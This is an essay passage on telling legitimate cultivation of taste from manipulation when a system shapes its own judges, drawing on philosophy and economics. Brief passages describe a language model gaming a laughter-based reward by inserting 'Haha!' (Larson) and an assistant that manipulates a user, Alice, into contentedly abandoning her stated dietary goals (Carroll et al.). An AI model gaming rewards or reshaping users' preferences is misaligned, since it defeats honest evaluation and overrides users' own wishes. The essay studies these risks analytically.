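# Cultivating taste versus manipulating it when a system shapes its own judges

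## What changes when a system can change its own judges?

Some qualities lie largely in how people respond to a thing. A joke is funny because it amuses people, a dish is delicious because they enjoy eating it, and a song is moving because it stirs its listeners. The people who make such things, and increasingly the software that recommends or generates them, succeed or fail by responses such as laughs, ratings, repeat visits and hours of listening. They can improve those responses by making better jokes, dishes and songs, or by changing the audience so that it responds more warmly to the same work.

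Changing one's judges is sometimes cheating, but music teachers, critics and artists change their audiences all the time, and people often thank them for it. Taste here means a person's settled tendency to enjoy and approve of some things over others, together with the powers of perception behind it. A change in taste is cultivation if it comes about legitimately and manipulation if it doesn't. These definitions don't settle which changes count as cultivation, because people disagree about what makes a change legitimate.

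### A bridge and a joke

A bridge's strength is already fixed when an inspector certifies it. If the builder bribes the inspector, gets him drunk, or sends him on a course that teaches the wrong formulas, he may approve a bridge that will collapse under a loaded lorry. His altered opinion is mistaken, and anyone can find that out without relying on his judgment.

Philosophers call funniness a response-dependent quality, meaning that it consists at least partly in the responses of suitable judges. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, traces the term to the philosopher Mark Johnston in 1989. The stock example is colour: a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Antti Kauppinen's *Response-Dependence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general pattern for moral qualities: an action has the quality if and only if a certain kind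 of person, in certain circumstances, would respond to it in a certain way. Theories differ in how they specify the person, the circumstances and the response. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, in effect specifies them for comedy: something is funny if appropriate people, by grasping it, get the sort of pleasure that tends towards laughter.

Kauppinen adds that the theory has to describe the circumstances without just stipulating that they are whatever it takes to get the answer right. One could say that even a circle is whatever a perfect circle detector would call circular, but that works only because the description of the detector already assumes a fact about shapes.

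Suppose we change an audience so that people who sat stony-faced through a deadpan comic in January laugh at the same set in June. No physical test can show which reaction was right, and the change may simply have made them different judges. If funniness depends on what amuses suitable people, and these people are still suitable, then the set is funny to them in June and they have made no error.

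In *What Could It Mean to Say That Today's Stand-Up Audiences Are Too Sensitive?*, Deen (2020) asks how far an audience determines what is funny, because some comedians complain that student audiences have lost their sense of humour. Deen thinks it is too simple to say that whatever an audience tends to laugh at sets the standard. On that view the complaint makes no sense, because if people had radically different sensibilities, different things would be funny. But a blank wall is not funny just because it amuses people on nitrous oxide, and a clinically depressed person's silence does not make a good joke bad. A harder objection is that a whole audience of sober, healthy people might laugh at something that does not deserve it. Deen cites the philosopher Patrick Todd, who points out that if everyone felt inclined to laugh at genocide, this would tell us about the people and nothing about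 how amusing genocide is. So perhaps something is funny if it merits laughter, whether or not people laugh.

This again allows an audience to be mistaken, but someone then has to assess merit, and Deen looks for the people best placed to do it. The targets of a joke know a lot about denigration, though their offence may stop them hearing it as a joke. Comedians know the craft, but years of playing to other comedians may have numbed them. Every candidate has a history that shaped their sensibility. Laughing gas is easy to rule out, because it makes people laugh at anything. The June audience is a harder case, because it laughs at the deadpan comic but still not at the wall. To decide whether to trust June's verdict over January's, we have to know what happened to the audience in between, which we can't learn by studying the joke.

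(Not every response-dependent concept leaves this much room. Pettit sets out an account on which appearances only help to fix which physical property the word "red" names, perhaps a certain profile of reflected light. On that account, tampering with everyone's eyes would make them wrong about red things. It is hard to see what the matching property of jokes would be. Incongruity is the best-supported candidate, and as Deen notes, some incongruities frighten people or merely make them curious.)

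### When the laugh is the target

A reaction-defined objective is a goal that counts something as good to the extent that its audience responds well to it. Response-dependence is a property of the quality being judged, not of the goal, and one can be present without the other. For example, a builder whose pay depends only on an inspector's signature has a reaction-defined objective, even though the strength of a bridge doesn't depend on anyone's response. Bribing the inspector is plainly fraud in this case, because anyone else can test the bridge by driving a loaded lorry over it. The problem is harder when the quality is also response-dependent, because no such test can distinguish better work from a more pliable audience.

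Such objectives are already in use. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained a language model to be good-humoured in ordinary office conversation. Part of the reward, the number that training tries to increase, was based on how likely a second model, acting as the audience, was to begin its next response with laughter. Larson found that adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the score, as did laughter from the other speaker, though neither makes the reply wittier. These shortcuts exploit the measurement without changing the judge. Without the added "Haha!", the audience model responds as before. A system that deals with the same people for months could also change what they find funny, so that they are really amused when they laugh.

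Judges' standards also change without anyone trying to change them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked people's votes on language models that had not changed. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The paper's explanation is that people judge each product by their experience with the whole category, so an unchanged system looks worse as its rivals improve. It would be odd to call the later voters mistaken, since they had seen better systems. Scores fell in this case, but the result shows that ratings can change a lot while the work stays the same, and anyone who optimises a rating might want to make judges more lenient.

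### Preferences, and preferences about preferences

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. They admit that researchers use the word loosely, often for beliefs and moods as well.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how one wants them to change. A guilty pleasure involves one, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. In an example from Ashton and Franklin, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because they feel they are missing out on a whole cuisine. People also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from their own learning and experience, and object when an outsider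 changes their preferences without permission. Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate the shifts a user welcomes from those the user doesn't, and that tracing what a recommender caused will never do it alone. They concede that their proposal has a gap, because a recommender could change the user's meta-preferences first.

Influence needs a more exact definition, because people's preferences change anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare the path a person's preferences take with the system and the path they would have taken without it. They write θ for the person's state of mind at a given moment, and each θ comes with its own reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Let π be the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), let π_noop be the policy of doing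 nothing, and let H be the number of time steps. The system influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

The system has influenced someone if its presence changes the probability of any of their possible histories. A person who would have changed in the same way without the system has not been influenced, however large the change. The system can also influence someone by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened, so that they stay as they were.

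The definition does not treat influence as inherently bad. Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants and therapy chatbots as cases where influence may be the main reason to build the system. The comparison point is not free of influence either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) opens with a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over one weekend. It collects evidence that people form their preferences through dealings with tools, institutions and one another, and even by answering questions about what they prefer. If so, switching the recommender off leaves the listener under the influence of friends, radio stations and advertisers. The comparison still shows how much difference the recommender made, but not whether that difference was good.

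Carroll and colleagues give an uncomfortable example of that gap. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has been trained to increase her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries, which satisfies her more than encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, truly satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did. The Alice who made the request would be horrified. The definition of influence gives no reason to side with either the earlier Alice or the later one.

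### Three ways of coming to love jazz

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values change over a life rather than merely unfolding from something fixed in childhood. This is the first step of a longer argument about what she calls the Value Change Problem. Her shortest argument for it is that nobody starts with a complete picture of the world. People meet things they have never considered, and to take any stance on them they have to form a new value. She then asks which changes are legitimate, and compares three people who all come to love jazz.

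Daniel begins by finding it dull. He goes to a concert with a friend who adores the music and secretly sleeps through parts of it. But he has an inkling that he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate. Gradually the music starts to sound different to him, and in the end he appreciates it as deeply as his friend does. (The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration.)

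Elsa joins a cult that reveres the love of jazz. The cult makes its members love jazz through coercive persuasion, using psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs.

Finley has no particular view of jazz. A content recommender then shows Finley video after video about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable, and she places Finley's case between them. Finley had no inkling to follow and wasn't trying to learn anything. The recommender was probably designed more to earn its owner revenue than to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can feed compulsive habits. But nobody coerced or drugged Finley, and many people have found a lifelong love through something that happened to come on.

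All three end up loving the same music, so the difference between Daniel and Elsa cannot be whether jazz is good or bad to love. Ammann concludes that legitimacy depends on how a taste changes rather than which taste results, much as political philosophers discuss a government's legitimacy in terms of its procedures. Her reason is that the change alters the standard by which anyone would judge it. Before the change, Daniel expects weeks of jazz to be boring, but afterwards he thinks they were well spent. Elsa could say the same just as sincerely after the cult has changed her taste, so approval after the fact cannot distinguish the cult's influence from the friend's.

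Judging these changes only by how much pleasure they bring would give us a fixed standard, but it would miss most people's objection to what happened to Elsa, which doesn't depend on how much she enjoys the records. Ammann considers a similar account of a man named Garry, who learns to love poetry. It suggests that Garry always valued pleasure and has merely found another source of it. Applied to jazz, this would mean that nothing deep has changed in any of these people, and that the best route is the one that yields the most pleasure. If the cult's drugs worked well enough, Elsa would then come out ahead of Daniel, and the only complaints left would concern side effects.

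A stronger objection is that people take on the tastes of nearly every group they join, often after first pretending to share them out of politeness, and mostly nobody minds. So a process account cannot condemn all social pressure without condemning most of ordinary life. Ammann allows for grey areas and degrees of legitimacy. As a starting point, she proposes judging a change by how far the person directs it and can still steer it once it has begun. But a legitimate process doesn't guarantee a good result. Daniel could come to enjoy something cruel through free and attentive study, and other people could still object to the cruelty.

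### Two opposite errors

In the abstract of her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann says that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. She thinks a designer who considered only Elsa's case, and decided that a system should leave people's tastes alone, would be making a second mistake.

Ammann's example of the second error is George, who asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant picks whatever best fits the values George already has, it will satisfy him but make him less likely ever to care about something new. Lock-in occurs when this entrenches a person's present preferences and prevents later legitimate changes. The harm is easy to miss because George has no reason to complain. Ammann compares this to a society that systematically kept its members from pursuits that might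 change them. Most people would call that society authoritarian even if everyone's current wishes were met. Ashton and Franklin make a similar point about the person who wants to like mushrooms. A system that catered to this person's current tastes could trap them in a preference they would rather lose.

It is hard to stop a system from manipulating taste without also stopping it from cultivating taste. A recommender that showed Finley only what Finley already liked would have prevented both the obsession and the interest in jazz. Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and found that every one either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing.

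A designer therefore needs some way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and writers on the subject have proposed four tests:

- Reflective endorsement: a change is legitimate if the person approves of the new preference after considering it and how it arose.
- Reversibility: a change is legitimate if the person could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening, or undo it later.
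- Transparency: a change is legitimate if whoever brought it about did not hide the influence from the person.
- The engagement of reason: a change is legitimate if it came about through the person's own perception and judgement, with nothing bypassing them.

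## How do people come to like what they once disliked?

To apply any of the four tests, we need to know what happens in a person when their taste changes. Someone who once hated blue cheese and now loves it may have got used to the smell, come to associate the cheese with good evenings, or begun to notice flavours they had missed. We couldn't tell which of these happened just from what they buy.

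### Learning to like food

Babies are born liking sweet tastes and rejecting sour and bitter ones, so anyone who enjoys black coffee has overcome an inborn dislike. Babies start to like salt at about four months. They accept most foods when they begin eating solids, become wary of unfamiliar ones as toddlers, and often become more adventurous again later.

The simplest way to get over a dislike of a food is to keep tasting it. Hausner, Olsen and Møller (2012) found that repeated tasting made two- and three-year-olds more willing to eat an unfamiliar vegetable, and that pairing it with another flavour also worked. The main change is probably in the child's wariness.

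People can also come to like a flavour because of its effect on the body. Smit and Blackburn (2005) gave people drinks with identical flavours, some containing caffeine and theobromine (the stimulants in chocolate) and others a placebo. Over several tastings, people came to strongly prefer the drink with the stimulants. They had learned to connect its flavour with a pleasant effect, and there is no reason to think they had learned to perceive the flavour better.

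Other people's example also matters. Children copy what their families eat. Adults sometimes try to acquire a taste by acting as though they already had it, such as by ordering oysters and praising them until they really enjoy them. The motive is often status, but someone who first ate oysters to impress a client may later eat them alone because they taste good to him.

People can come to like a food without becoming less sensitive to its taste. Supertasters, who find bitter and spicy foods more intense than most people do, often stick to mild dishes, but many of the adventurous ones seek out strong flavours. They taste the bitterness as sharply as other supertasters do, and they enjoy it.

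A conditioned preference is a liking that comes from repetition, association or reward, without any improvement in the ability to perceive or discriminate. Tasting, reward and example can all produce one, but they can also accompany real learning. A person who drinks a lot of coffee, for example, may start to tell a good cup from a burnt one. Psychologists have run experiments on exposure and expertise to distinguish this learning from conditioning.

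### The key in the wine cask

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic account of how people learn taste. It starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's feeling about a poem can be false. The other is that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. Hume accepts both beliefs. He thinks that although feelings can't be false, some people are better equipped to have them than others.

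Hume explains one part of that equipment, which he calls delicacy, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Delicacy, for Hume, means noticing every ingredient in a mixture and perceiving each one exactly.

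A physical test can therefore check the perceptual part of taste, but no such test could settle whether the deadpan comic was funny. Finding the key proved that there was iron in the wine, not that iron makes wine worse. A drinker who enjoyed the metallic note would not have been wrong about what was in the cask.

Hume says that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but they would have found it harder to convince anyone. He wants general rules of composition to serve the same purpose in literature as the key found in the cask. The critic shows a doubter that he already accepts some rule in obvious cases, and that the same rule applies to the passage he failed to appreciate. The doubter then has to conclude that the fault is his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* points out, however, that Hume never gives a clear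 example of such a rule.

People naturally differ in delicacy, but Hume thinks practice improves it more than anything else. A newcomer to an art has a confused feeling about a work as a whole and can say only hesitantly whether it is good or bad. With experience, the newcomer begins to see the merits and faults of each part. Hume recommends going through any important work more than once, because a first reading is too hurried to show how the parts are related.

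Comparison also changes what a person enjoys. Hume notes that even the crudest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, and would delight a person who had never seen another. Someone used to much better painting finds it painful to look at. Hume also mentions a showy kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. On this account, cultivation takes pleasures away as well as adding them, and someone offering to improve another person's taste might reasonably be expected to say so.

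The judge must also be free of prejudice, setting aside any friendship or enmity towards the author and adopting the point of view of the work's intended audience. Finally, the judge needs good sense to see how the parts fit together and serve the work's purpose. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five qualities, and he admits that such people are rare.

Some changes in taste move a person neither towards that standard nor away from it. Hume suggests that a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, because passions cool and people choose authors as they choose friends. The reader need not have found any fault in Ovid. Hume calls such differences blameless. We couldn't tell from a list of favourite authors alone whether practice or age had changed the reader's taste.

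If good judges are the people who like the best works, and the best works are the ones good judges like, the account is circular. Hume's five qualities of a good judge break the circle, but someone still has to decide whether a critic's feelings are delicate enough or the comparisons well chosen. Hume replies that these are questions of fact, which people can argue over like any others. Ducasse, in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed*, thinks there is no fact about whose taste is good. He says that people who speak of good taste can only mean their own taste, that of people they like, or that of people they want to be liked by. The key in the cask is a fair answer to Ducasse about who can perceive what, but he can still say that what people ought to like is a separate question.

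### Why take the judges' advice?

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what Hume's judges like, even if we could identify them. A woman who is happy with pop songs seems to have no reason to exchange them for works that please a different sort of person.

Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces, works that people have admired over long periods and across great cultural distances. Their survival is evidence that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) describes his ideal critics as people whose sensibilities let them appreciate masterpieces fully. When such a critic loves a less famous work, that is evidence that the woman with the pop songs could find it rewarding too if she developed her own sensibility. On this account, the critic's liking is a clue to what she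 could come to enjoy, but it has no authority over her. Mill similarly appealed to competent judges who know both of the pleasures being compared.

Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, doubts that people can reliably know how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work. What a person appreciates depends on their character and their past, and refining their taste changes that character. The more thoroughly they refine it, the less they can predict how they will respond afterward.

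*On the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2015) raises a different difficulty through an imaginary man named Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. Oscar, an ideal critic, promises him access to all the aesthetic value in the world if he perfects his sensibility. Oliver is tempted and afraid. Levinson had worried that people with perfected tastes would all be alike, but Riggle doesn't think this can explain Oliver's fear, since hardly anyone minds if a stranger in another city shares all their favourites. Oliver stands to lose his attachment to particular works, much as someone who moves away may lose close friends. Riggle also quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home and did not envy the Italians their skies.

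Riggle accepts that tastes change all the time and that people welcome it when friends introduce them to new bands, so he doesn't object to every change in taste. Oliver could perhaps add Mozart and keep Radiohead. But if Hume is right about comparison, Oliver can't be sure in advance that he would still like Radiohead once he could compare it with Mozart. Levinson's argument gives him a reason to try new things, but it doesn't show that gaining Mozart would be worth losing Radiohead.

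### What a critic does

Hume noticed that many people perceive beauty only faintly on their own, but relish a fine stroke once someone points it out. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg explained how this happens in *Critical Communication* (1949). His example, which Page revisits in *Aesthetic Communication* (2025), is the critic Ludwig Goldscheider's remark about a wavelike contour in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. From the remark, viewers know to look for a wavy outline rather than a colour, a mass or a straight line. They don't learn what is good about the outline, since plenty of bad pictures have wavy lines too. To find that out, they have to look along the row of lit figures in the foreground. If the remark succeeds, they see a quality there that the words did not convey. Isenberg called such guidance "directions for perceiving".

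Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) helps to explain why people have to look for themselves. Whether a vase is delicate depends on features visible to anyone with normal eyesight, such as its pale colour and thin curves. But no list of these features guarantees delicacy, because another pale, thin vase may be insipid, and telling the two apart takes a trained eye. A critic therefore can't prove from a description that the vase is delicate. Instead, the critic points out a curve or a patch of colour, offers a metaphor, compares the vase with another, and tries again in different words until the listener sees the delicacy or gives up.

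Page works through a longer example, taken from the art historian T. J. Clark's book on Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake* (1648). In Page's paraphrase, Clark judges that the picture's balance centres on a woman on the path, whose bright figure lets the painting accommodate the darkness of nature. A reader who has never seen the picture can't tell whether her brightness cancels the darkness, makes up for it, or simply sits beside it. A reader looking at the painting can check the remark against its details. The snake and the corpse are in the dark bottom left corner. Light from the upper left falls on the woman, who stretches out an arm towards a running man. He is drawn towards her, but his eyes are fixed on the body. A viewer who at first saw a handsome landscape with an accident in one corner may now see a man suspended between the woman and the body, with the whole composition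 arranged around him. If she looks carefully and still sees only an accident in a corner, the remark has failed for her, whatever Clark's reputation.

Page thinks the usual view, which philosophers took from Isenberg, is too simple. A viewer could look at every figure in the right order and still miss the kind of balance Clark means. Clark also tells his readers that he takes the picture to be about how much death and terror nature can contain while remaining something people value. This interpretation is hard to reduce to an instruction about where to look. Page allows that Isenberg may have meant more than literal eye movements. On Page's account, the viewer who follows Clark comes to understand how the parts belong together and can restate his remark in her own words.

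An example from Kendall Walton, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), supports Page here. Walton imagines an art form called guernicas, which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces that stick out from the wall like relief maps. Seen as a painting, Picasso's picture is violent and dynamic. Seen as a guernica, it stands out for being flat and looks cold or lifeless, perhaps even restful. The canvas and the viewer's eyesight are the same in both cases, so a critic can change what someone sees in a work by teaching them which category it belongs to, though philosophers disagree about whether this counts as giving reasons.

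When Clark's readers look and see what he described, that is weaker evidence than the key in the cask. Nobody had told the kinsmen that there was iron in the wine, whereas Clark's readers know what they are supposed to see before they look, and some may see it because he said so.

### Acting on half a reason

A critic can help someone who is already willing to look, but it is less clear why a person who finds a kind of music dull should keep listening to it. In Ammann's example, Daniel spent several weeks listening to jazz that bored him. He had no need to acquire the taste if he already valued jazz, but if he didn't, the value of jazz seems to have given him no reason to spend those weeks on it.

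Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about this puzzle. If Daniel made the effort only for something he already valued, such as his friend's good opinion, he could have stopped as soon as the friend was satisfied, and convincingly pretending to enjoy himself would have worked just as well. Callard compares students who take a music appreciation class. One wants an easy credit, so a top mark gives her all she wanted. Another hopes to learn to love the music, and if she gets the top mark but still gets nothing out of a symphony, she has failed by her own standard.

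Callard says that the second student acts on a proleptic reason. She knows that she only partly grasps the value of music, and she acts in order to grasp it better. One part of her reason is whatever can move her now, perhaps admiration for the teacher or the chocolate she has promised herself if she stays awake to the end. The other part is the value of the music as she hopes one day to know it. Her present motives get her through the symphony, but she regards them as stand-ins for a better one that she doesn't have yet.

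This differs from training oneself towards a goal one already understands. A man who makes himself like vegetables for his health knows what health is worth to him, and can check at any point whether the plan is working. The music student expects her own standard of success to improve along the way. On Callard's account, she comes to recognise reasons for listening that she couldn't before, and she counts this as learning something about music.

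That last step assumes that there was something to learn. Someone joining a cult may also sense a great good she can't yet see clearly, and distrust her doubts because she is a beginner. At the start, her experience could be hard to distinguish from Daniel's. Callard shows how it can be rational to begin before one can fully say why, but doesn't tell a beginner which inklings to trust. Aspiration also doesn't explain every change in taste. Toddlers who come to like a new vegetable aren't aspiring to anything, and neither was Finley, who just watched what came on.

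### Fixed tastes and growing skill

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker offered an explanation in which Daniel's tastes never change. Alfred Marshall had observed that hearing good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) reply that talk of changing tastes explains very little, and that economists do better to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They argue that the listener instead builds up skill, which makes each hour of listening more rewarding.

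In their model people don't want concert tickets for their own sake. They want music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

U = U(M, Z)

M_j = M(t_j, S_j)

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

U is the person's satisfaction, M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else they enjoy. In period j the person listens for t_j hours with musical skill S_j, which depends on the appreciation they produced in earlier periods and on their education, E_j. More time and more skill both increase appreciation, and skill also increases the appreciation gained from an extra hour. Stigler and Becker call the habit a beneficial addiction if past appreciation raises present skill, so that ∂S_j/∂M_{j−v} > 0 for every earlier period j−v.

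Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener has five free hours a month for music or television. Her appreciation of music is the hours she listens multiplied by her skill, M = t × S. Her skill starts at 1, and each unit of appreciation adds 0.1 to the next month's skill. Television always gives her two units of enjoyment an hour. Her satisfaction is U = M + Z, where Z is her total enjoyment from television.

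| Month | Skill | Five hours of music | Five hours of television | Gain from choosing music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 10 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 7.50 | 10 | −2.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 11.25 | 10 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 16.88 | 10 | +6.88 |

In the first month music is half as enjoyable as television. A person who thinks only about tonight will watch television every night and never find out how enjoyable music could become. A person who looks four months ahead will choose music, because it gives her 40.6 units in total, compared with 40 from television. The formula for U is the same in the fourth month as it was at the start, although her friends would say that she had come to love music. A unit of appreciation took her an hour in the first month and takes her about 18 minutes in the fourth.

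Stigler and Becker express this as a fall in the price of appreciation, by which they mean what it costs her to produce:

π = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the appreciation she gets from one more hour, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later. If an hour is worth £12, the first term falls from £12 in month 1 to about £3.56 in month 4. A explains why she might keep listening through the dull months. A shrinks as she gets older because she has fewer years left to use the skill, so the model predicts that people will invest more in new tastes when they are young.

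In a harmful addiction, unlike a beneficial one, past consumption reduces the benefit of later consumption. Each time a heroin user takes the drug, the stock of "euphoric capital" falls, so later doses produce less euphoria. Use can still grow if the person's demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its price. Stigler and Becker suggest using this sensitivity as a test, with high sensitivity pointing to a beneficial addiction and low sensitivity to a harmful one. They use "harmful" only to describe the sign of the effect in their equation, not to say that taking the drug is unwise.

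Stigler and Becker say that their thesis that tastes don't change can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. But much of the disagreement is about what the word "taste" means. They restate their own result as a rise in the satisfaction that an hour of music brings, which sounds much like what Marshall said. And if taste includes powers of perception, a rise in S is already a change in taste.

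This account differs in substance from Callard's, though. The woman in the table values appreciation from the beginning and knows roughly how much she will get in month 4, so she can accept the dull months as a means to it. Daniel couldn't have filled in the fourth row, because he had only an inkling that there was something to hear, and a person who can't yet hear it isn't well placed to say how many units it will be worth.

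A more serious gap, for separating cultivation from manipulation, is that S can rise for any reason. Stigler and Becker call S skill, but their equations require only that listening becomes more rewarding. Daniel's S rises because he learns to follow what the players are doing. Suppose Elsa's cult gives her a drug whenever she listens, and each session makes the next more pleasant by the same amount as Daniel's sessions do for him. Her table would match his in every row. The test of price sensitivity wouldn't separate them either, since both habits count as beneficial and both listeners get the same enjoyment from an hour. To tell them apart, we would have to ask what each can now hear, and the model has no variable for that.

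They openly acknowledge a similar indifference in their treatment of advertising. In that part of the model, what a household gets from a product depends partly on its knowledge of the product, which may be "real or fancied". An advertisement that teaches drinkers to notice the fruit in a wine enters the equation in the same place as one that falsely claims the wine is rare, and both allow the seller to charge more.

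## May a producer create the wants it satisfies?

Advertisers pay to make people want products and then sell them those products. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this undermines the usual case for producing more goods. He called the problem the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. The same problem arises when someone runs a system whose objective is defined by users' reactions and offers their enthusiasm as proof that it serves them well, because it is unclear what that enthusiasm proves if the system produced it.

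### More goods or fewer demons

The argument takes up one chapter of the book. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, begins with a belief that he thinks defies common sense, that people's wants stay just as urgent however much they already have. He admits that he can't disprove it. Nobody can show that a man suffered more from hunger when he was poor than he suffers now from envy of his neighbour's new car. So Galbraith asks where the wants come from. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

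1. Economists defend producing more on the ground that it satisfies people's wants.
2. That defence works only if the wants exist independently of the production.
3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. So those wants can't show that the extra production makes people better off.

To support the second step, Galbraith imagines demons that attack a man every morning and give him a passion, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring the demons, we should applaud anyone who finds him the goods. Galbraith says a society can have an admirable case for satisfying even odd wants, including those that may have frivolous or immoral origins. But if the man had reared the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether getting rid of some demons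 would help him more than buying more goods.

For the third step, Galbraith describes two ways in which production creates wants. One is emulation, in which households come to want what their neighbours buy. The other is advertising, on which he says American firms spent about $110 billion in 1987 (the figure comes from a later edition). He adds that a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food, so a want that advertising can create can't be very urgent. This last point is weak, because parents may need a lot of persuading to have a child vaccinated, and that doesn't make the child's need for the vaccine any less urgent.

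Galbraith concludes that a want can't be urgent if somebody had to contrive it, and that such a want can't justify the production that gave rise to it. The second conclusion is much easier to defend, as one of his own examples shows. A charitable man collects money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor keeps the beds full by knocking down pedestrians with his car. A pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed as urgently as any other patient, but that doesn't mean the town is better off with a full hospital than it would be if the doctor drove more carefully.

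Galbraith's formal conclusion is modest. He says we can no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher, and that their welfare may be the same.

### A taste for Jane Austen

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, replied in a 1961 essay, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. Hayek accepts that production gives rise to wants. He thinks our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to desire everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. He argues that if a desire were unimportant because it wasn't innate, all of human culture would be unimportant.

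Hayek applies the argument to books. Nobody wanted literature before anyone had produced any, and his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. Schools try to instil a taste for literature in children, and even employ writers to help. Hayek asks whether it is reprehensible for producers to create a want in this way, or whether a pupil's love of poetry is worth nothing because a teacher contrived it.

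This seems to me decisive against Galbraith's first conclusion.

If publishers helped create the desire for novels, they couldn't defend novels merely by pointing out that readers want them. They would have to say what people gain by coming to want them. Most teachers of literature could answer that, and perhaps the maker of a new detergent could do so for its product, but sales figures alone wouldn't be an answer in either case.

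Galbraith partly invited the objection by counting emulation as part of the process. Nearly all culture spreads by emulation, so a broad version of his argument applies to poetry as well as detergent. But DiLorenzo's introduction goes too far in attributing to Galbraith the view that only innate needs are useful, which is hard to reconcile with his willingness to satisfy wants of frivolous origin.

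### Rivals and neighbours

Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denies that any producer can, and complains that Galbraith uses phrases such as "fruits of" production to suggest that they can without saying so.

Hayek gives two reasons. First, every producer tries to win consumers over, but their uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the surroundings that shape a person's tastes, and the consumer still chooses between their offers. Second, even if only one producer were putting pressure on each consumer, he thinks the much more powerful example of other people would soon offset any harm.

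It isn't obvious why Hayek should concede anything here. If the origin of a want has no bearing on its importance, it shouldn't matter whether one firm determined it or a thousand firms competed to influence it. Deliberate control can't be the whole problem either, because a teacher also exercises it by choosing poems for pupils who can't leave the room. Hayek may be thinking that a pupil who has learned to like poetry can later read any poet, or none, whereas a firm that determined people's wants would leave them nothing to choose.

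Econlib's biography of Galbraith offers some evidence for Hayek's side. In 1967 Galbraith wrote that General Motors made about half of all American cars, so its designs were the fashion rather than a response to it. By 2005 the company's share of the American market was less than half what it had been in 1967, which suggests that it could not determine what drivers wanted.

But the sales that General Motors lost went to other carmakers. Rivalry stopped one firm from deciding which car people wanted, though it may not have stopped the industry as a whole from making them want a new one every few years. Galbraith's claim is about production in general, so it requires only this industry-wide influence. Producers sometimes advertise together. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, mentions British hat-makers who advertised hats in general, and a campaign for potatoes,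 paid for jointly by farmers, packers and processors, that no potato grower had reason to oppose.

Other people's example protects a consumer from a producer's influence only while most of those people remain unpersuaded. Hayek himself says that consumers whom a producer has swayed will go on to influence the rest.

### When the display adapts to the shopper

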